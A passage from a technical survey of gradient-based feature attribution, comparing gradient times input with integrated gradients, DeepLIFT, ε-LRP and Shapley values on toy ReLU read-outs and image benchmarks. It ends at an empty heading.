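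Many networks use the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$, as their only non-linearity. The function $q$ then consists of straight segments that meet at kinks, and for a positive feature the integral becomes a sum over the kinks between zero and $a_i$:

$$\phi_i - \Delta_i = \sum_k s_k J_k,$$

where $s_k$ is the position of a kink and $J_k$ is the change in slope there, going from left to right. Without a kink in that range, the score is exact. This gives one reason to expect better scores at later layers, since fewer units remain that could switch on or off during a removal. But it's only a tendency. One layer of ReLUs is enough to build three of the four failures below, so the guarantee is already gone one layer before the penultimate layer.

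### Four small read-outs

The baseline is zero in each case. Where there are two features, the table gives their scores in order.

| Case | Read-out and activation | Drop when all features go to zero | Gradient times input | Removal effect | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Threshold | $\mathrm{ReLU}(u - 1)$ at $u = 2$ | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
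| Product | $u_1u_2$ at $(2, 3)$ | 6 | 6 and 6 | 6 and 6 | 3 and 3 |
| Backup | $\max(u_1, u_2)$ at $(2, 1)$ | 2 | 2 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 2 and 0 |

In the saturation example from Sundararajan and colleagues, the output rises with $x$ until $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so the score is zero, even though removing the feature lowers the output from 1 to 0. The slope drops by 1 at the kink, so the error is $1 \times (-1) = -1$, as the formula predicts. Integrated gradients gives the correct score because half of its path from 0 to 2 lies on the rising part.

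Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the input barely helps. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes this variant, which multiplies the SmoothGrad average by the input. With a noise standard deviation of 0.5, a noisy copy of $x = 2$ falls on the rising part only about 2% of the time, so the score is about 0.05 instead of 1.

Saturation can also make the removal test misleading. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses the function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - u_1 - u_2)$ at $(1, 1)$. Either feature alone keeps the output at 1, so both removal effects are zero. Gradient times input also gives two zeros, so it passes any test that removes one feature at a time, even though removing both features lowers the output from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients assigns one half to each feature.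 Softmax can saturate in a similar way, which matters in the attention layers of language models.

In the threshold case the error has the opposite sign. The slope above the threshold is 1, and gradient times input applies it to the whole activation, including the first unit, which has no effect on the output. The exaggeration is largest relative to the output just above the threshold. At $u = 1.01$, the output is 0.01 and the score is 1.01. Shrikumar and colleagues give an example with a threshold of 10, where the score jumps from 0 to slightly more than 10 as the input passes the threshold, while the output barely changes.

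For the product, gradient times input matches both removal effects, but its scores add up to 12 when the output is only 6. More generally, if the output is $v = u_1^{m_1}u_2^{m_2}$, gradient times input gives feature $i$ the score $m_i v$, the removal effect is $v$ for each feature, and integrated gradients gives $m_i v/(m_1 + m_2)$. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) uses this last formula, together with a continuity condition, to single out integrated gradients. In the example, 6 and 6 are the better scores for predicting what happens if a feature disappears, while the 3 and 3 from integrated gradients are better for dividing the output among the features.

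The backup case is the one where integrated gradients also misses the removal effect. The output is the larger of the two features, so removing the stronger one lowers it only from 2 to 1, the value of the weaker one. Gradient times input gives the stronger feature the full 2 because the output depends only on that feature near the current point. Integrated gradients gives the same score because its path shrinks both features together, so the weaker one never becomes the larger. The Shapley values, 1.5 and 0.5, are the only scores discussed here that are nonzero for the weaker feature, but they match neither removal effect (1 and 0).

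None of these four cases reverses the sign of a score, because that requires the output to rise over one range of the feature and fall over another. For example, $q(t) = t - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t - 1)$ rises up to $t = 1$ and then falls. At $t = 1.5$ the output is 0.5, so removing the feature lowers it by 0.5, but the slope is −1 and the score is −1.5. Someone using this score to decide whether the feature supports the output would get the wrong answer.

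### When the scores add up to the output

Consider a read-out made of linear maps and ReLUs, with no bias terms. Multiplying all its features by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies every value inside it by $\alpha$, so the same ReLUs stay on and $g(\alpha a) = \alpha\,g(a)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $\alpha$ at $\alpha = 1$ gives Euler's theorem for such functions:

$$\sum_i a_i\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial a_i} = g(a).$$

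The left side is the sum of the gradient-times-input scores. Since $g(0) = 0$, the scores are complete with respect to a zero baseline.

*Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) turns this into a design choice: remove the bias from every layer, and one gradient computation gives the same scores as integrated gradients with a zero baseline. The result also covers functions that satisfy $g(\alpha a) = \alpha^k g(a)$ for some $k \geq 1$. The gradient at $\alpha a$ is then $\alpha^{k-1}$ times the gradient at $a$, and averaging over the path gives

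$$\phi_i^{\text{IG}} = a_i\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial a_i}(a)\int_0^1 \alpha^{k-1}\,d\alpha = \frac{1}{k}\,a_i\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial a_i}(a).$$

The maximum has $k = 1$, so the two methods agree in the backup case. The product has $k = 2$, so integrated gradients gives half the gradient times input score. The backup case also shows that completeness does not guarantee accurate removal effects. Its scores of 2 and 0 sum to the output, but the first is twice the true removal effect.

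Most trained networks have biases, so around a given activation a ReLU read-out has the form $g(a) = \nabla g(a)\cdot a + \beta(a)$, where $\beta(a)$ is the biases' contribution through the active units. The gradient-times-input scores add up to $g(a) - \beta(a)$. In the threshold case $\beta$ is −1, and in the saturation case it is 1, which is the entire output.

With a linear read-out, the bias $\beta$ is the same for every input, so it cancels when the output after removing a feature is subtracted from the output before. Inside a ReLU network, $\beta$ changes whenever a unit switches on or off, and *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) therefore argues that an explanation must include the biases. The paper also proves that a list of feature scores cannot satisfy both completeness and weak dependence, the requirement that scores within one linear piece of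 the network depend only on that piece's weights. It proposes reporting separate scores for the biases. Together, the feature and bias scores account for the whole output, but they don't show how it would change if a feature were removed.

Integrated gradients also needs a condition to satisfy completeness. Bilodeau and colleagues point out in an appendix that the original claim of completeness is too broad. It is enough for the function to have a bounded slope and be differentiable at almost every point of the path. The maximum of $u_1$ and $u_2$ fails this condition at $(1, 1)$, because the whole path from zero runs along the crease $u_1 = u_2$, where the function is not differentiable.

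### DeepLIFT and relevance propagation

DeepLIFT avoids the flat-slope problem by running the model twice, once on the actual input and once on a reference input. For each non-linear unit, its Rescale rule replaces the derivative with the change in the unit's output between the two runs divided by the change in its input. The method chains these ratios backwards like ordinary derivatives and multiplies the result by the feature's difference from its reference value.

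In the saturation case with a reference of zero, the ReLU's input goes from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0. The ratio of output change to input change is $(0 - 1)/(-1 - 1) = \tfrac{1}{2}$, whereas the derivative would be 0. The two minus signs in the function cancel, so the score is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 = 1$, which matches the removal effect. The threshold case gives the same ratio and score.

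In layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), each neuron divides its share of the output score among its inputs in proportion to their weight times activation, which is what each adds to the neuron's total. The variant ε-LRP adds a small number ε to this total before dividing by it, to prevent division by zero. Ancona and colleagues prove that ε-LRP is equivalent to gradient times input with the derivative of each non-linearity $\sigma$ replaced by $\sigma(z)/z$.

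ε-LRP replaces the derivative with the ratio $\sigma(z)/z$, and whether this helps depends on the non-linearity. For the hyperbolic tangent, which levels off at 1, the ratio is the average slope between 0 and $z$. At $z = 5$ the derivative is about 0.0002 and the ratio is about 0.2. A single input of 5 with a weight of 1 gets a score of 0.001 from gradient times input and 1.0 from ε-LRP. Removing the input changes the output by 1.0, which matches the ε-LRP score.

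For a ReLU, the ratio of output to input and the derivative are both 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. So ε-LRP reduces to gradient times input, provided that ε is negligible and any biases are included in the denominators, and it fails in the same way. In the saturation case, the hidden ReLU has an activation of zero, so it receives no share of the output, and all of the output is attributed to the bias. Sundararajan and colleagues list LRP among the methods that deal with flat gradients, but Ancona and colleagues' proof contradicts this for ε-LRP in ReLU networks.

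Ancona and colleagues also prove that ε-LRP equals DeepLIFT with a zero reference if the network has no biases and every non-linearity is zero at zero, which holds for the ReLU and the hyperbolic tangent but not for the sigmoid. Gradient times input, ε-LRP and DeepLIFT with a zero reference therefore coincide in a ReLU network without biases. Xplique's documentation states the conditions more loosely, as a zero baseline and zero biases. A hyperbolic tangent network without biases meets both, but gradient times input still differs from the other two methods. With a sigmoid, ε-LRP becomes unstable near zero. At $z = 0.01$, the ratio of the sigmoid's output to its input is about 50, while its slope is 0.25.

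DeepLIFT's scores always add up to the change in output from the baseline in networks without multiplications, but Ancona and colleagues show that this fails for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$. At $(2, 3)$ the output is 3, but DeepLIFT gives both features a score of 3 if the ordinary derivative is used for the multiplication. Integrated gradients gives 2.25 and 0.75. Shrikumar and colleagues note that, for the minimum of two features, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule assigns everything to the smaller one, although both matter. Their second rule, RevealCancel, treats positive and negative contributions separately and comes closer to Shapley values.

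The scores can also depend on how the network is written. For non-negative features, $\min(u_1 + u_2, 1)$ can be written as $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - u_1 - u_2)$ or as $1 - h + u_2 - \mathrm{ReLU}(u_2 - h)$ with $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - u_1)$. At $(2, 2)$, with a reference of zero, DeepLIFT gives each feature half of the output for the first form, but gives $u_1$ one third and $u_2$ two thirds for the second. Gradient times input gives the same scores for both forms, because equal functions have equal derivatives, but here both scores are zero.

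### The baseline and shifted features

Gradient times input has an implicit baseline of zero, so a feature whose value is zero always gets a score of zero, even when its absence affects the output. Suppose the logit for "boat" contains −3 times a "wheels" coefficient that averages 0.8 over the data. In a photograph without wheels, the coefficient and its score are both zero. But compared with an average photograph, the absence of wheels raises the logit by 2.4, which is the score that a mean baseline gives.

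A more basic objection is that the zero point may be only a convention of the encoding. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) add a constant vector $m$ to every input and subtract $w \cdot m$ from the bias of each first-layer neuron with weights $w$. The biases cancel the shift, as they did for the hidden neuron that moved from 4 to 14, so all activations, outputs and gradients stay the same. But the score of feature $i$ changes by $m_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$.

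The demonstration used handwritten digits and a ReLU network that reaches 98.3% accuracy. One version of the network takes pixels between 0 and 1, with a background of 0, and the other takes pixels between −1 and 0. In the second version the bright strokes have the value 0, so gradient times input gives them a score of zero, and the heat-maps of the two versions differ. The plain gradient gives identical maps for both. Integrated gradients gives different maps if its baseline is the zero vector, but not if the baseline is the minimum pixel value, which shifts with the data.

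The minimum is a safe baseline only against a uniform shift. When Kindermans and colleagues added an image of a checkered box instead of a constant, the box appeared in the heat-maps of integrated gradients under every baseline they tried. They also chose a shift that made a cat appear in the explanation of a digit. This is easy with gradient times input, because a shift of $m_i = \hat{s}_i/(\partial f/\partial x_i) - x_i$ produces any chosen score $\hat{s}_i$ at a pixel with a non-zero gradient.

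A zero baseline is easier to defend for sparse, non-negative latent features. Zero is their lowest value, so it coincides with the minimum baseline, whose attributions did not change under the uniform shift. Zero is also their most common value, so shifting such a feature by 10 would be noticeable because it would equal 10 on most inputs and no longer be sparse.

The reply works for features that are often at zero, but non-negativity alone is not enough. If a concept's coefficient lies between 3 and 5 on every image of a class, one can subtract 3 from it and add three times the concept's direction to each reconstruction as a constant. Every reconstructed activation stays the same and no coefficient becomes negative, but a coefficient of 4 becomes 1, so the concept's score falls to a quarter of its original value. This can plausibly happen when the images used for extraction all come from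 one class, because they share some content. A histogram of each coefficient is enough to check for it.

A meaningful zero doesn't make the estimate more accurate, either. All the features in the four cases were non-negative and had a zero baseline, and three of the cases still produced a wrong score. Removing a strongly active feature is a large step, while a first-order estimate works best for small ones. A baseline nearer to the current value can help. With baseline $b$, the error is

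$$\int_b^{a_i} (s - b)\,q''(s)\,ds,$$

which only includes curvature between $b$ and $a_i$. In the threshold case, a baseline of 1 gives a score of $(2 - 1) \times 1 = 1$, the exact effect of lowering the feature to 1.

Zero is an ordinary value for any single sparse feature, but a real input is unlikely to set every feature to zero at once. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT compare the input with that all-zero state when they use a zero baseline. A mean baseline, however, would give a small score to almost every inactive feature in a dictionary of tens of thousands. Zero therefore seems the better default for sparse features, at least if the question is what the active features contribute.

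### What local scores can and cannot establish

*Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* also gives a local version of its sign-based definition of faithfulness, which considers only small enough changes to a feature. The plain gradient is locally faithful in sign for every differentiable classifier, and no locally faithful method can give a feature a score whose sign is opposite to the gradient's. Only the gradient meets a stronger, quantitative version, which requires the scores to predict the effect of small changes with an error that shrinks faster than the change itself.

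The paper does not treat gradient times input, but one can check the product against its definitions. If all features are non-negative, the product has the same sign as the gradient for active features and is zero for the rest. The definition does not constrain features with zero scores, so gradient times input is locally faithful in sign. This no longer holds for raw inputs with negative values. In both cases, the product generally fails the quantitative version of the definition, because it equals the gradient only where a feature's value is 1 or its slope is 0.

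A local guarantee may cover a very small range. In the paper's example, the logistic function of $x^2$, the probability falls from 0.56 at $x = -0.5$ to 0.50 at $x = 0$, then rises to 0.73 at $x = 1$, so no single sign describes the feature's effect. If the read-out is monotonic in the feature, a non-zero gradient has the correct sign for a change of any size. If the feature is also non-negative, a non-zero gradient-times-input score has the same sign as the removal effect, even when its size is wrong.

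The paper recommends the gradient over competing methods for continuous data, partly because of a test with logistic regression. On three datasets, the gradient ranked the features exactly as the model's weights did, while the rank correlation for SHAP was between −0.07 and 0.27. But weights are slopes, so this test favors the gradient over methods that estimate contributions, such as SHAP and gradient times input.

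The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, appears to threaten a much wider range of methods. It concerns someone who sees only a feature's score and has to decide between two hypotheses about the model near the current input, for instance that the output rises or falls with the feature. The person's decision rule has a specificity, the worst-case chance of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and a sensitivity, the worst-case chance of rejecting it when the second is true. Ignoring the score and tossing a coin gives values that add up to 1. The theorem states that for any attribution method that is complete and linear,

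$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

so no rule is guaranteed to beat the coin. Linear means here that if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy both properties.

The theorem assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood, and that the model class contains functions that behave in any chosen way inside the neighbourhood and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption.

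A one-feature example shows the idea of the proof. Suppose the feature has the value 2 and the baseline is zero. Model A is $f(u) = u$. Model B rises in a straight line from 0 at $u = 0$ to 2.5 at $u = 1.5$, then falls as $4 - u$. Both outputs equal 2 at $u = 2$ and 0 at $u = 0$, so any complete method gives both models a score of 2, even though near $u = 2$ the output of A rises with $u$ and the output of B falls. However two models differ near the input, their behaviour outside that neighbourhood can always be chosen so that their scores match.

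Bilodeau and colleagues never mention gradient times input, and their theorem does not cover it because the method is linear in their sense but not complete, as the saturation, threshold and product cases show. The method would be complete on ReLU networks without biases, but that class is too narrow for the theorem. In an intermediate step of the proof, they show that in a rich class, any local behaviour can occur together with any score from a complete and linear method. Local behaviour determines the gradient-times-input score, so the method cannot be complete on any such class.

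In the example, gradient times input distinguishes model A, which scores 2, from model B, which scores −2. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient can perfectly detect whether a model is sensitive to sufficiently small changes of a feature. This result also holds for gradient times input when the feature's value is known and nonzero, because dividing the score by that value recovers the gradient. When the feature's value is zero, the score is zero for all models, so it detects sensitivity no better than guessing.

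This doesn't establish that the method is reliable for removal, because the effect of removal to zero depends on how the model behaves far from the current input. Model C agrees with model A from $u = 1.5$ upwards but falls linearly from 5 at $u = 0$ to 1.5 at $u = 1.5$. Gradient times input gives both models a score of 2, but the removal effects are 2 for model A and −3 for model C. The same construction works in any rich class, so without further knowledge of the read-out, gradient times input can do no better than guessing at the removal effect. If it predicts removal effects well in latent space, that must be because trained read-outs are close to linear over the relevant range, which only measurements can show.

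Some other results in the same paper are weaker than they look. One proposition is that, for the models $a u^n - u$ at $u = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, complete and linear methods get the sign of the slope wrong at least a quarter of the time. The proof relies on an unstated assumption that the baseline's mean is zero. For $n = 2$ and a single baseline value of 0.9, which the stated conditions allow, the error rate is only about 1%. The main theorem doesn't depend on this assumption.

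Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question and running the model many times instead of using attribution scores. They estimate that, if the model's slope is bounded, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect with over 90% sensitivity whether it reacts to small changes in ten features. That many runs of a whole network take a lot of compute, but in latent space only the read-out has to run again.

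Axioms such as completeness are a poor guide for choosing a method. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that the usual axioms tend to lead to similar attributions. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. That result is about disagreement between equally good models, so it does not rule out an accurate score for one particular read-out.

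### The methods side by side

The table below covers the same four cases, with a zero baseline and a read-out with $d$ features. The ε-LRP and DeepLIFT entries use the ordinary derivative for the multiplication in the product case and the form $u_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(u_1 - u_2)$ for the maximum.

| Method | Cost | Do the scores add up? | Saturation | Threshold | Product | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
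| Occlusion | $d + 1$ forward passes | If features do not interact | 1 | 1 | 6, 6 | 1, 0 |
| Gradient times input | One forward and one backward pass | In ReLU networks without biases | 0 | 2 | 6, 6 | 2, 0 |
| ε-LRP | One forward and one backward pass | Without biases, if every non-linearity is zero at zero | 0 | 2 | 6, 6 | 2, 0 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | Two forward passes and one backward pass | If the network has no multiplications | 1 | 1 | 6, 6 | 2, 0 |
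| Integrated gradients | About 20 to 300 gradient computations | Yes, under mild smoothness conditions | 1 | 1 | 3, 3 | 2, 0 |
| Shapley values (exact) | Up to $2^d$ forward passes | Yes | 1 | 1 | 3, 3 | 1.5, 0.5 |

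## Tests on pixels and other raw inputs

Gradient times input has a poor reputation mostly because of experiments on images. Many of those experiments tested only the plain gradient or integrated gradients. Several also measured something other than removal effects, such as how much an attribution map changes when the model changes or how well the marked pixels predict the label. It therefore takes care to determine which results count against gradient times input and which of those also apply to latent features.

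### Maps that barely change when the weights are random

An attribution is supposed to explain a particular model, so it should change when the model does. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of a trained image network with random numbers, starting at the output and working down, and compared the new maps with the original. They also compared maps from an ordinary network with maps from one trained on shuffled labels. In their summary of the results, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021, *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*) say that the plain gradient passes, while gradient times input, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (which drops negative values on the way back) fail because their maps stay much the same.

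For gradient times input, the reason is that the picture is one of the two factors and doesn't change. Suppose 20% of the pixels are white, with the value 1, and the rest are black, with the value 0. If we multiply the picture by two unrelated sets of gradients, each drawn at random from a normal distribution, the absolute scores of the two maps have a correlation of 0.58, because both maps are zero on every black pixel. With the signs kept, the correlation is zero. How badly the method does therefore depends a lot on whether the comparison ignores signs, as a viewer looking only for outlines does.

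A sharp outline is therefore no evidence that a map reflects anything the network learned, though the scores can still be correct. Setting a black pixel to zero changes nothing, whatever the weights, so zero is the correct score in both networks. An exact attribution can fail this test, because in a linear model with random weights, gradient times input still gives the exact effect of every removal, yet its map resembles the one from the trained model.

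Later researchers criticised the test on other grounds. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of task confounds the results, and used simple custom tasks to show that some of the original conclusions may be artefacts. Binder and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, showed that uninformative noise maps pass the test easily. They also noted that randomising the upper layers preserves the scale of the activations below. A channel with a large activation will probably still contribute strongly to the output, so a good attribution should change only partly.

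That last argument also applies to latent features. If 50 of an autoencoder's 32,768 features are active, two maps with unrelated random gradients share almost all of their zeros, and their absolute scores have a correlation of 0.64. The shared zeros would make the method look even worse than it does on pixels, though they are just as harmless here. It would be more useful to compare only the active features and keep the signs.

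Another test compares trained and random networks by how perturbing the most salient input changes their output, instead of by how their saliency maps look. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (Afifi, 2026) ran this test on networks that plan delivery routes by choosing one stop at a time. Perturbing the stop with the largest gradient changed the decision in 47% to 49% of steps in trained networks, but in only 12% to 27% of steps in networks with random weights. The 27% came from an attention-based encoder, and Afifi takes it as a sign that part of this encoder's saliency comes from its architecture. Near ties between stops are at least as likely an explanation, because the perturbation lowered the log-probability of the chosen stop by only 0.01 on average in the random network, against 6.18 in the trained one. The experiment used the plain gradient, but the same comparison would work for gradient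 times input at any layer.

### A network with a known answer

Nobody knows what the correct attribution map looks like for a trained network, even when the data is designed. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on two images that each contained one object in the centre and another near the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy but relied only on the edge objects, and it did no better than guessing when shown the central objects alone. They therefore set a network's weights by hand.

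Their main network identifies the most common colour among several patches on a dark grey background. A colour detector outputs 1 for each pixel whose red, green and blue values exactly match a target colour, and 0 otherwise. The remaining layers sum these outputs, so each colour's logit is its pixel count. After the softmax, pixels of the winning colour raise its probability, pixels of the other target colours lower it, and the background has no effect.

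Zhang and colleagues scored maps against this answer using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, with a pass mark of 0.5. Integrated gradients failed with a black baseline (0, 0, 0) and passed with the true background colour (20, 20, 20), although the two look almost identical on a scale to 255. Occlusion behaved the same way. DeepSHAP, which builds on DeepLIFT to estimate Shapley values, found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign.

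Gradient times input was not among the methods they tried, but one can derive its scores from their formulas. To recognise the integer $N$, the detector uses

$$I_N(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(x) - I_{>N}(x)\big),$$
$$I_{>i}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big).$$

This function rises from 0 at $N-1$ to 1 at $N$ and falls back to 0 at $N+1$. A matching pixel is at the peak, where the slope is 1 from the left and −1 from the right. Software usually sets the slope of a ReLU at zero to 0, which makes the slope at the peak 1. An orange pixel with the values (255, 127, 0) then gets the scores 255, 127 and 0, a total of 382, for adding one to the count. A dark red target pixel with the values (10, 0, 0) also adds one but gets a total of only 10. With the slope from the right, the nonzero scores would all be negative.

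The same method is exact when applied after the colour detector in the same network. The features there are the detections, which are 1 at orange pixels and 0 elsewhere, and the read-out only adds them up. Gradient times input therefore gives 1 to every orange pixel and 0 to every other position, which is the right answer for the orange logit. The plain gradient would also give positive scores to some positions without orange.

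Training is unlikely to produce detectors this jagged, so the example exaggerates how bad pixel scores are in practice. But it shows why a poor result on pixels is weak evidence about later layers. The errors come from the non-linear steps between pixels and output, and an attribution to a hidden layer skips some of those steps.

### Removed pixels and unseen images

In removal tests, as mentioned earlier, blacking out pixels can change the output simply because the network never saw such images in training. Zhang and colleagues measured how far this can distort a benchmark. They added channels to their network that respond to any colour other than the targets and the background, and connected these channels to later layers at random. Blacking out pixels then has unpredictable effects, even though the network counts the known colours as before. They ranked eight attribution methods by agreement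 with the known answer and by each of three removal metrics. The table gives the rank correlation between the first ranking and each of the other three.

| Removal metric | Network reacts to unseen colours | Network ignores unseen colours |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.65 | 0.81 |

Sensitivity-N, a close relative of muFidelity, did best, and insertion, which starts from a blank image, did worst. These correlations are rough because they are based on only eight methods. Even without the strange colours, none of the metrics matched the known ranking perfectly, partly because that ranking considered only pixels that contributed positively.

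In latent space, setting features to zero can create unfamiliar activations, but a linear read-out applies the same weights to every activation, so it doesn't respond to these unpredictably. If non-linear layers remain, it can, and the problem grows with the number of features set to zero. The first few steps of a deletion curve are then more trustworthy than the rest.

### Retraining on what is left

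*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker et al., 2019) addressed the problem with a procedure called remove and retrain (ROAR). For every training and test image, ROAR removes the pixels that an attribution ranks highest. It then trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Because the new network is trained on masked images, a fall in accuracy should mean that the removed pixels carried information. The plain gradient did no better than a random choice of pixels. The benchmark also included integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, but not gradient times input.

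Shah and colleagues objected that this test covers only one end of the ranking. Their version, DiffROAR, trains one network on images that keep only the top $k$ percent of pixels and another on images that keep only the bottom $k$ percent, then subtracts the second network's accuracy from the first's. A positive difference means that the ranking puts the more informative pixels first. A random ranking scores zero on average.

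They ranked pixels by the absolute gradient and tested four image datasets. For ordinary networks the results varied:

- On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the score was positive at every $k$ below 100%.
- On Fashion MNIST, small pictures of clothing, the gradient did no better than a random ranking.
- On CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the score was negative for $k$ below 40%. The pixels with the smallest gradients predicted the label better than those with the largest.

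Adversarially trained networks, which are trained on images with small worst-case changes added, did much better. Their scores were positive on all four datasets and rose with stronger adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 with $k$ at 20%, three other architectures scored about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points with ordinary training and about 15 each with adversarial training.

An appendix ranks pixels by the gradient times the *sign* of the pixel value, which is closer to gradient times input. On Fashion MNIST, the ordinary network's ranking again did no better than a random one. On CIFAR-10, the signed ranking beat the absolute one for $k$ below 50%, but still did worse than the adversarially trained network's ranking. This still doesn't test gradient times input itself, because the sign leaves out how bright the pixel is.

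Retraining is also a doubtful test of faithfulness. Suppose two pixels always have the same value and the original network uses only the first. A faithful attribution ranks the first pixel highest. If we remove that pixel and train a new network, the new network will use the second pixel and lose no accuracy, so the correct attribution looks worthless. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure assumes retrained networks learn the same features as the original. A retrained network may also infer the class from the shape of the mask, since the mask depends on the image. This could account for part of the negative scores, because the bottom-ranked pixels can also form a pattern that reveals the class.

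Tests that skip the retraining are also inconclusive. Shah and colleagues got similar results without retraining on residual networks, but on simpler fully connected networks the ordinary models passed as well.

There's little reason to retrain when testing concepts in the last layer, because direct removal has no unseen-data problem with a linear read-out. Retraining would take little compute, since only a linear map has to be refitted, but it would measure what information the concepts contain about the label rather than how the existing read-out uses them. Correlated concepts would also cause the same problem as the twin pixels.

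### Gradients where the object could have been

Shah and colleagues built a dataset called BlockMNIST to find out why ordinary networks did so badly. Each image contains a handwritten 0 or 1 and a square patch with a fixed line pattern, one above the other in random order. Only the digit determines the class. Both ordinary and adversarially trained networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking the patch changed almost no predictions. Yet the gradient was large on both the patch and the digit in ordinary networks, while in adversarially trained ones it was large only on the digit.

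When the digit was always at the top, the problem disappeared from ordinary networks too. Shah and colleagues therefore call it feature leakage, meaning that the gradient is large wherever the digit could have been in some other image. The gradient correctly reflects that drawing the strokes of a digit over the patch would change the logit. The error is in treating the gradient as the contribution of what the patch actually contains.

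Shah and colleagues prove their result for a simplified dataset in which each image consists of $d$ blocks. One block, chosen at random from the first half, contains the signal, and the others contain only weak noise. For an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, they show that there is a maximum-margin solution whose gradient has the same size $c$ on every block in the first half, so the gradient does not show which of those blocks contains the signal. Multiplying the gradient by the input should help with this problem.

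The proof that the gradient fails on these data also shows that gradient times input finds the signal block. With ten blocks, the theorem requires the noise to be weaker than 1% of the signal. Summing the products within each block then gives the signal block a score of magnitude at least $0.99c$, and every other block at most $0.01c$.

BlockMNIST itself is less favourable to gradient times input because the patch has bright lines, so the product does not vanish there. The product was not tested, but integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad and occlusion all highlighted the patch in ordinary networks. Of these, relevance propagation is the most similar to gradient times input, since the two are equivalent in many ReLU networks, and in one architecture it sometimes highlighted *only* the patch. But occlusion measures the actual change in output,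 so its result suggests that the patch did affect the logit a little, without flipping the prediction. Some of the apparent leakage may therefore be faithful.

Sparse latent features resemble the simplified dataset. A concept for "digit in the top half" would have zero activation whenever the digit is at the bottom, so its score would be zero even if its gradient were large. Raw neurons that are active on nearly every image are more like the patch, so multiplying by their activation does less to keep a large gradient from producing a large score.

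### Gradients that point away from real images

The better results for adversarially trained networks suggest a problem with ordinary gradients themselves, which geometry may explain. Real images fill only a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel values. They are usually pictured as lying on a curved surface, called the data manifold. At each image, the tangent space contains the directions in which the image can change slightly and still look real. Training data constrain how a network's output varies along the surface, but place few constraints on how it varies in other directions.

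Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues propose in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* that attributions look meaningful to people to the extent that they lie in the tangent space. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses images to a short code and rebuilds them, and used it to generate images of handwritten digits from 10 numbers each. They computed the tangent space at each image from the autoencoder's derivatives, projected the attribution onto it, and divided the projection's length by the attribution's length. For a random attribution on a 1,024-pixel image, this fraction is about $\sqrt{10/1024} \approx 0.1$.

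On these digits, the plain gradient averaged 0.31, gradient times input 0.40, and the gradient of an adversarially trained network 0.68. Gradient times input also beat the plain gradient on the other five datasets. In all 580 comparisons in a user study, participants preferred the part of an attribution inside the tangent space to the part outside it. On CIFAR-10, they judged that gradient times input highlighted the object better than the plain gradient, by 217 to 36.

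All of this concerns plausibility, and the link to faithfulness is less clear. Suppose two neighbouring pixels always have the same value $t$ and the network computes $f(x) = 5x_1 - 4x_2$. On real images the output is just $t$, as it would be for $\tfrac{1}{2}x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_2$. The gradient $(5, -4)$ lies almost entirely outside the tangent space, and its component within that space has only 0.11 of its length. At $t = 2$ the scores are 10 and −8, which look like noise but correctly give the effect of blanking each pixel. Blanking the first, for example, takes the output from 2 to −8, a drop of 10. The scores are therefore faithful to how the network treats images that never occur, since blanking one pixel makes the two values differ.

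A small dictionary can remove this kind of noise. If the only concept is "both pixels together", with the direction $(1, 1)$ and the coefficient $t$, its slope is $5 - 4 = 1$ and its score is 2. Removing the concept lowers the output from 2 to 0, as predicted. In general, any part of the gradient at right angles to all the concepts doesn't affect their scores. This is an advantage of the 10 or 20 concepts one might extract for an image class. Sparse autoencoders may not have this advantage, because their many thousands of directions can combine to produce almost any activation. Like the two pixels, features that always occur together can also have large opposing scores.

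### Comparisons from 2026

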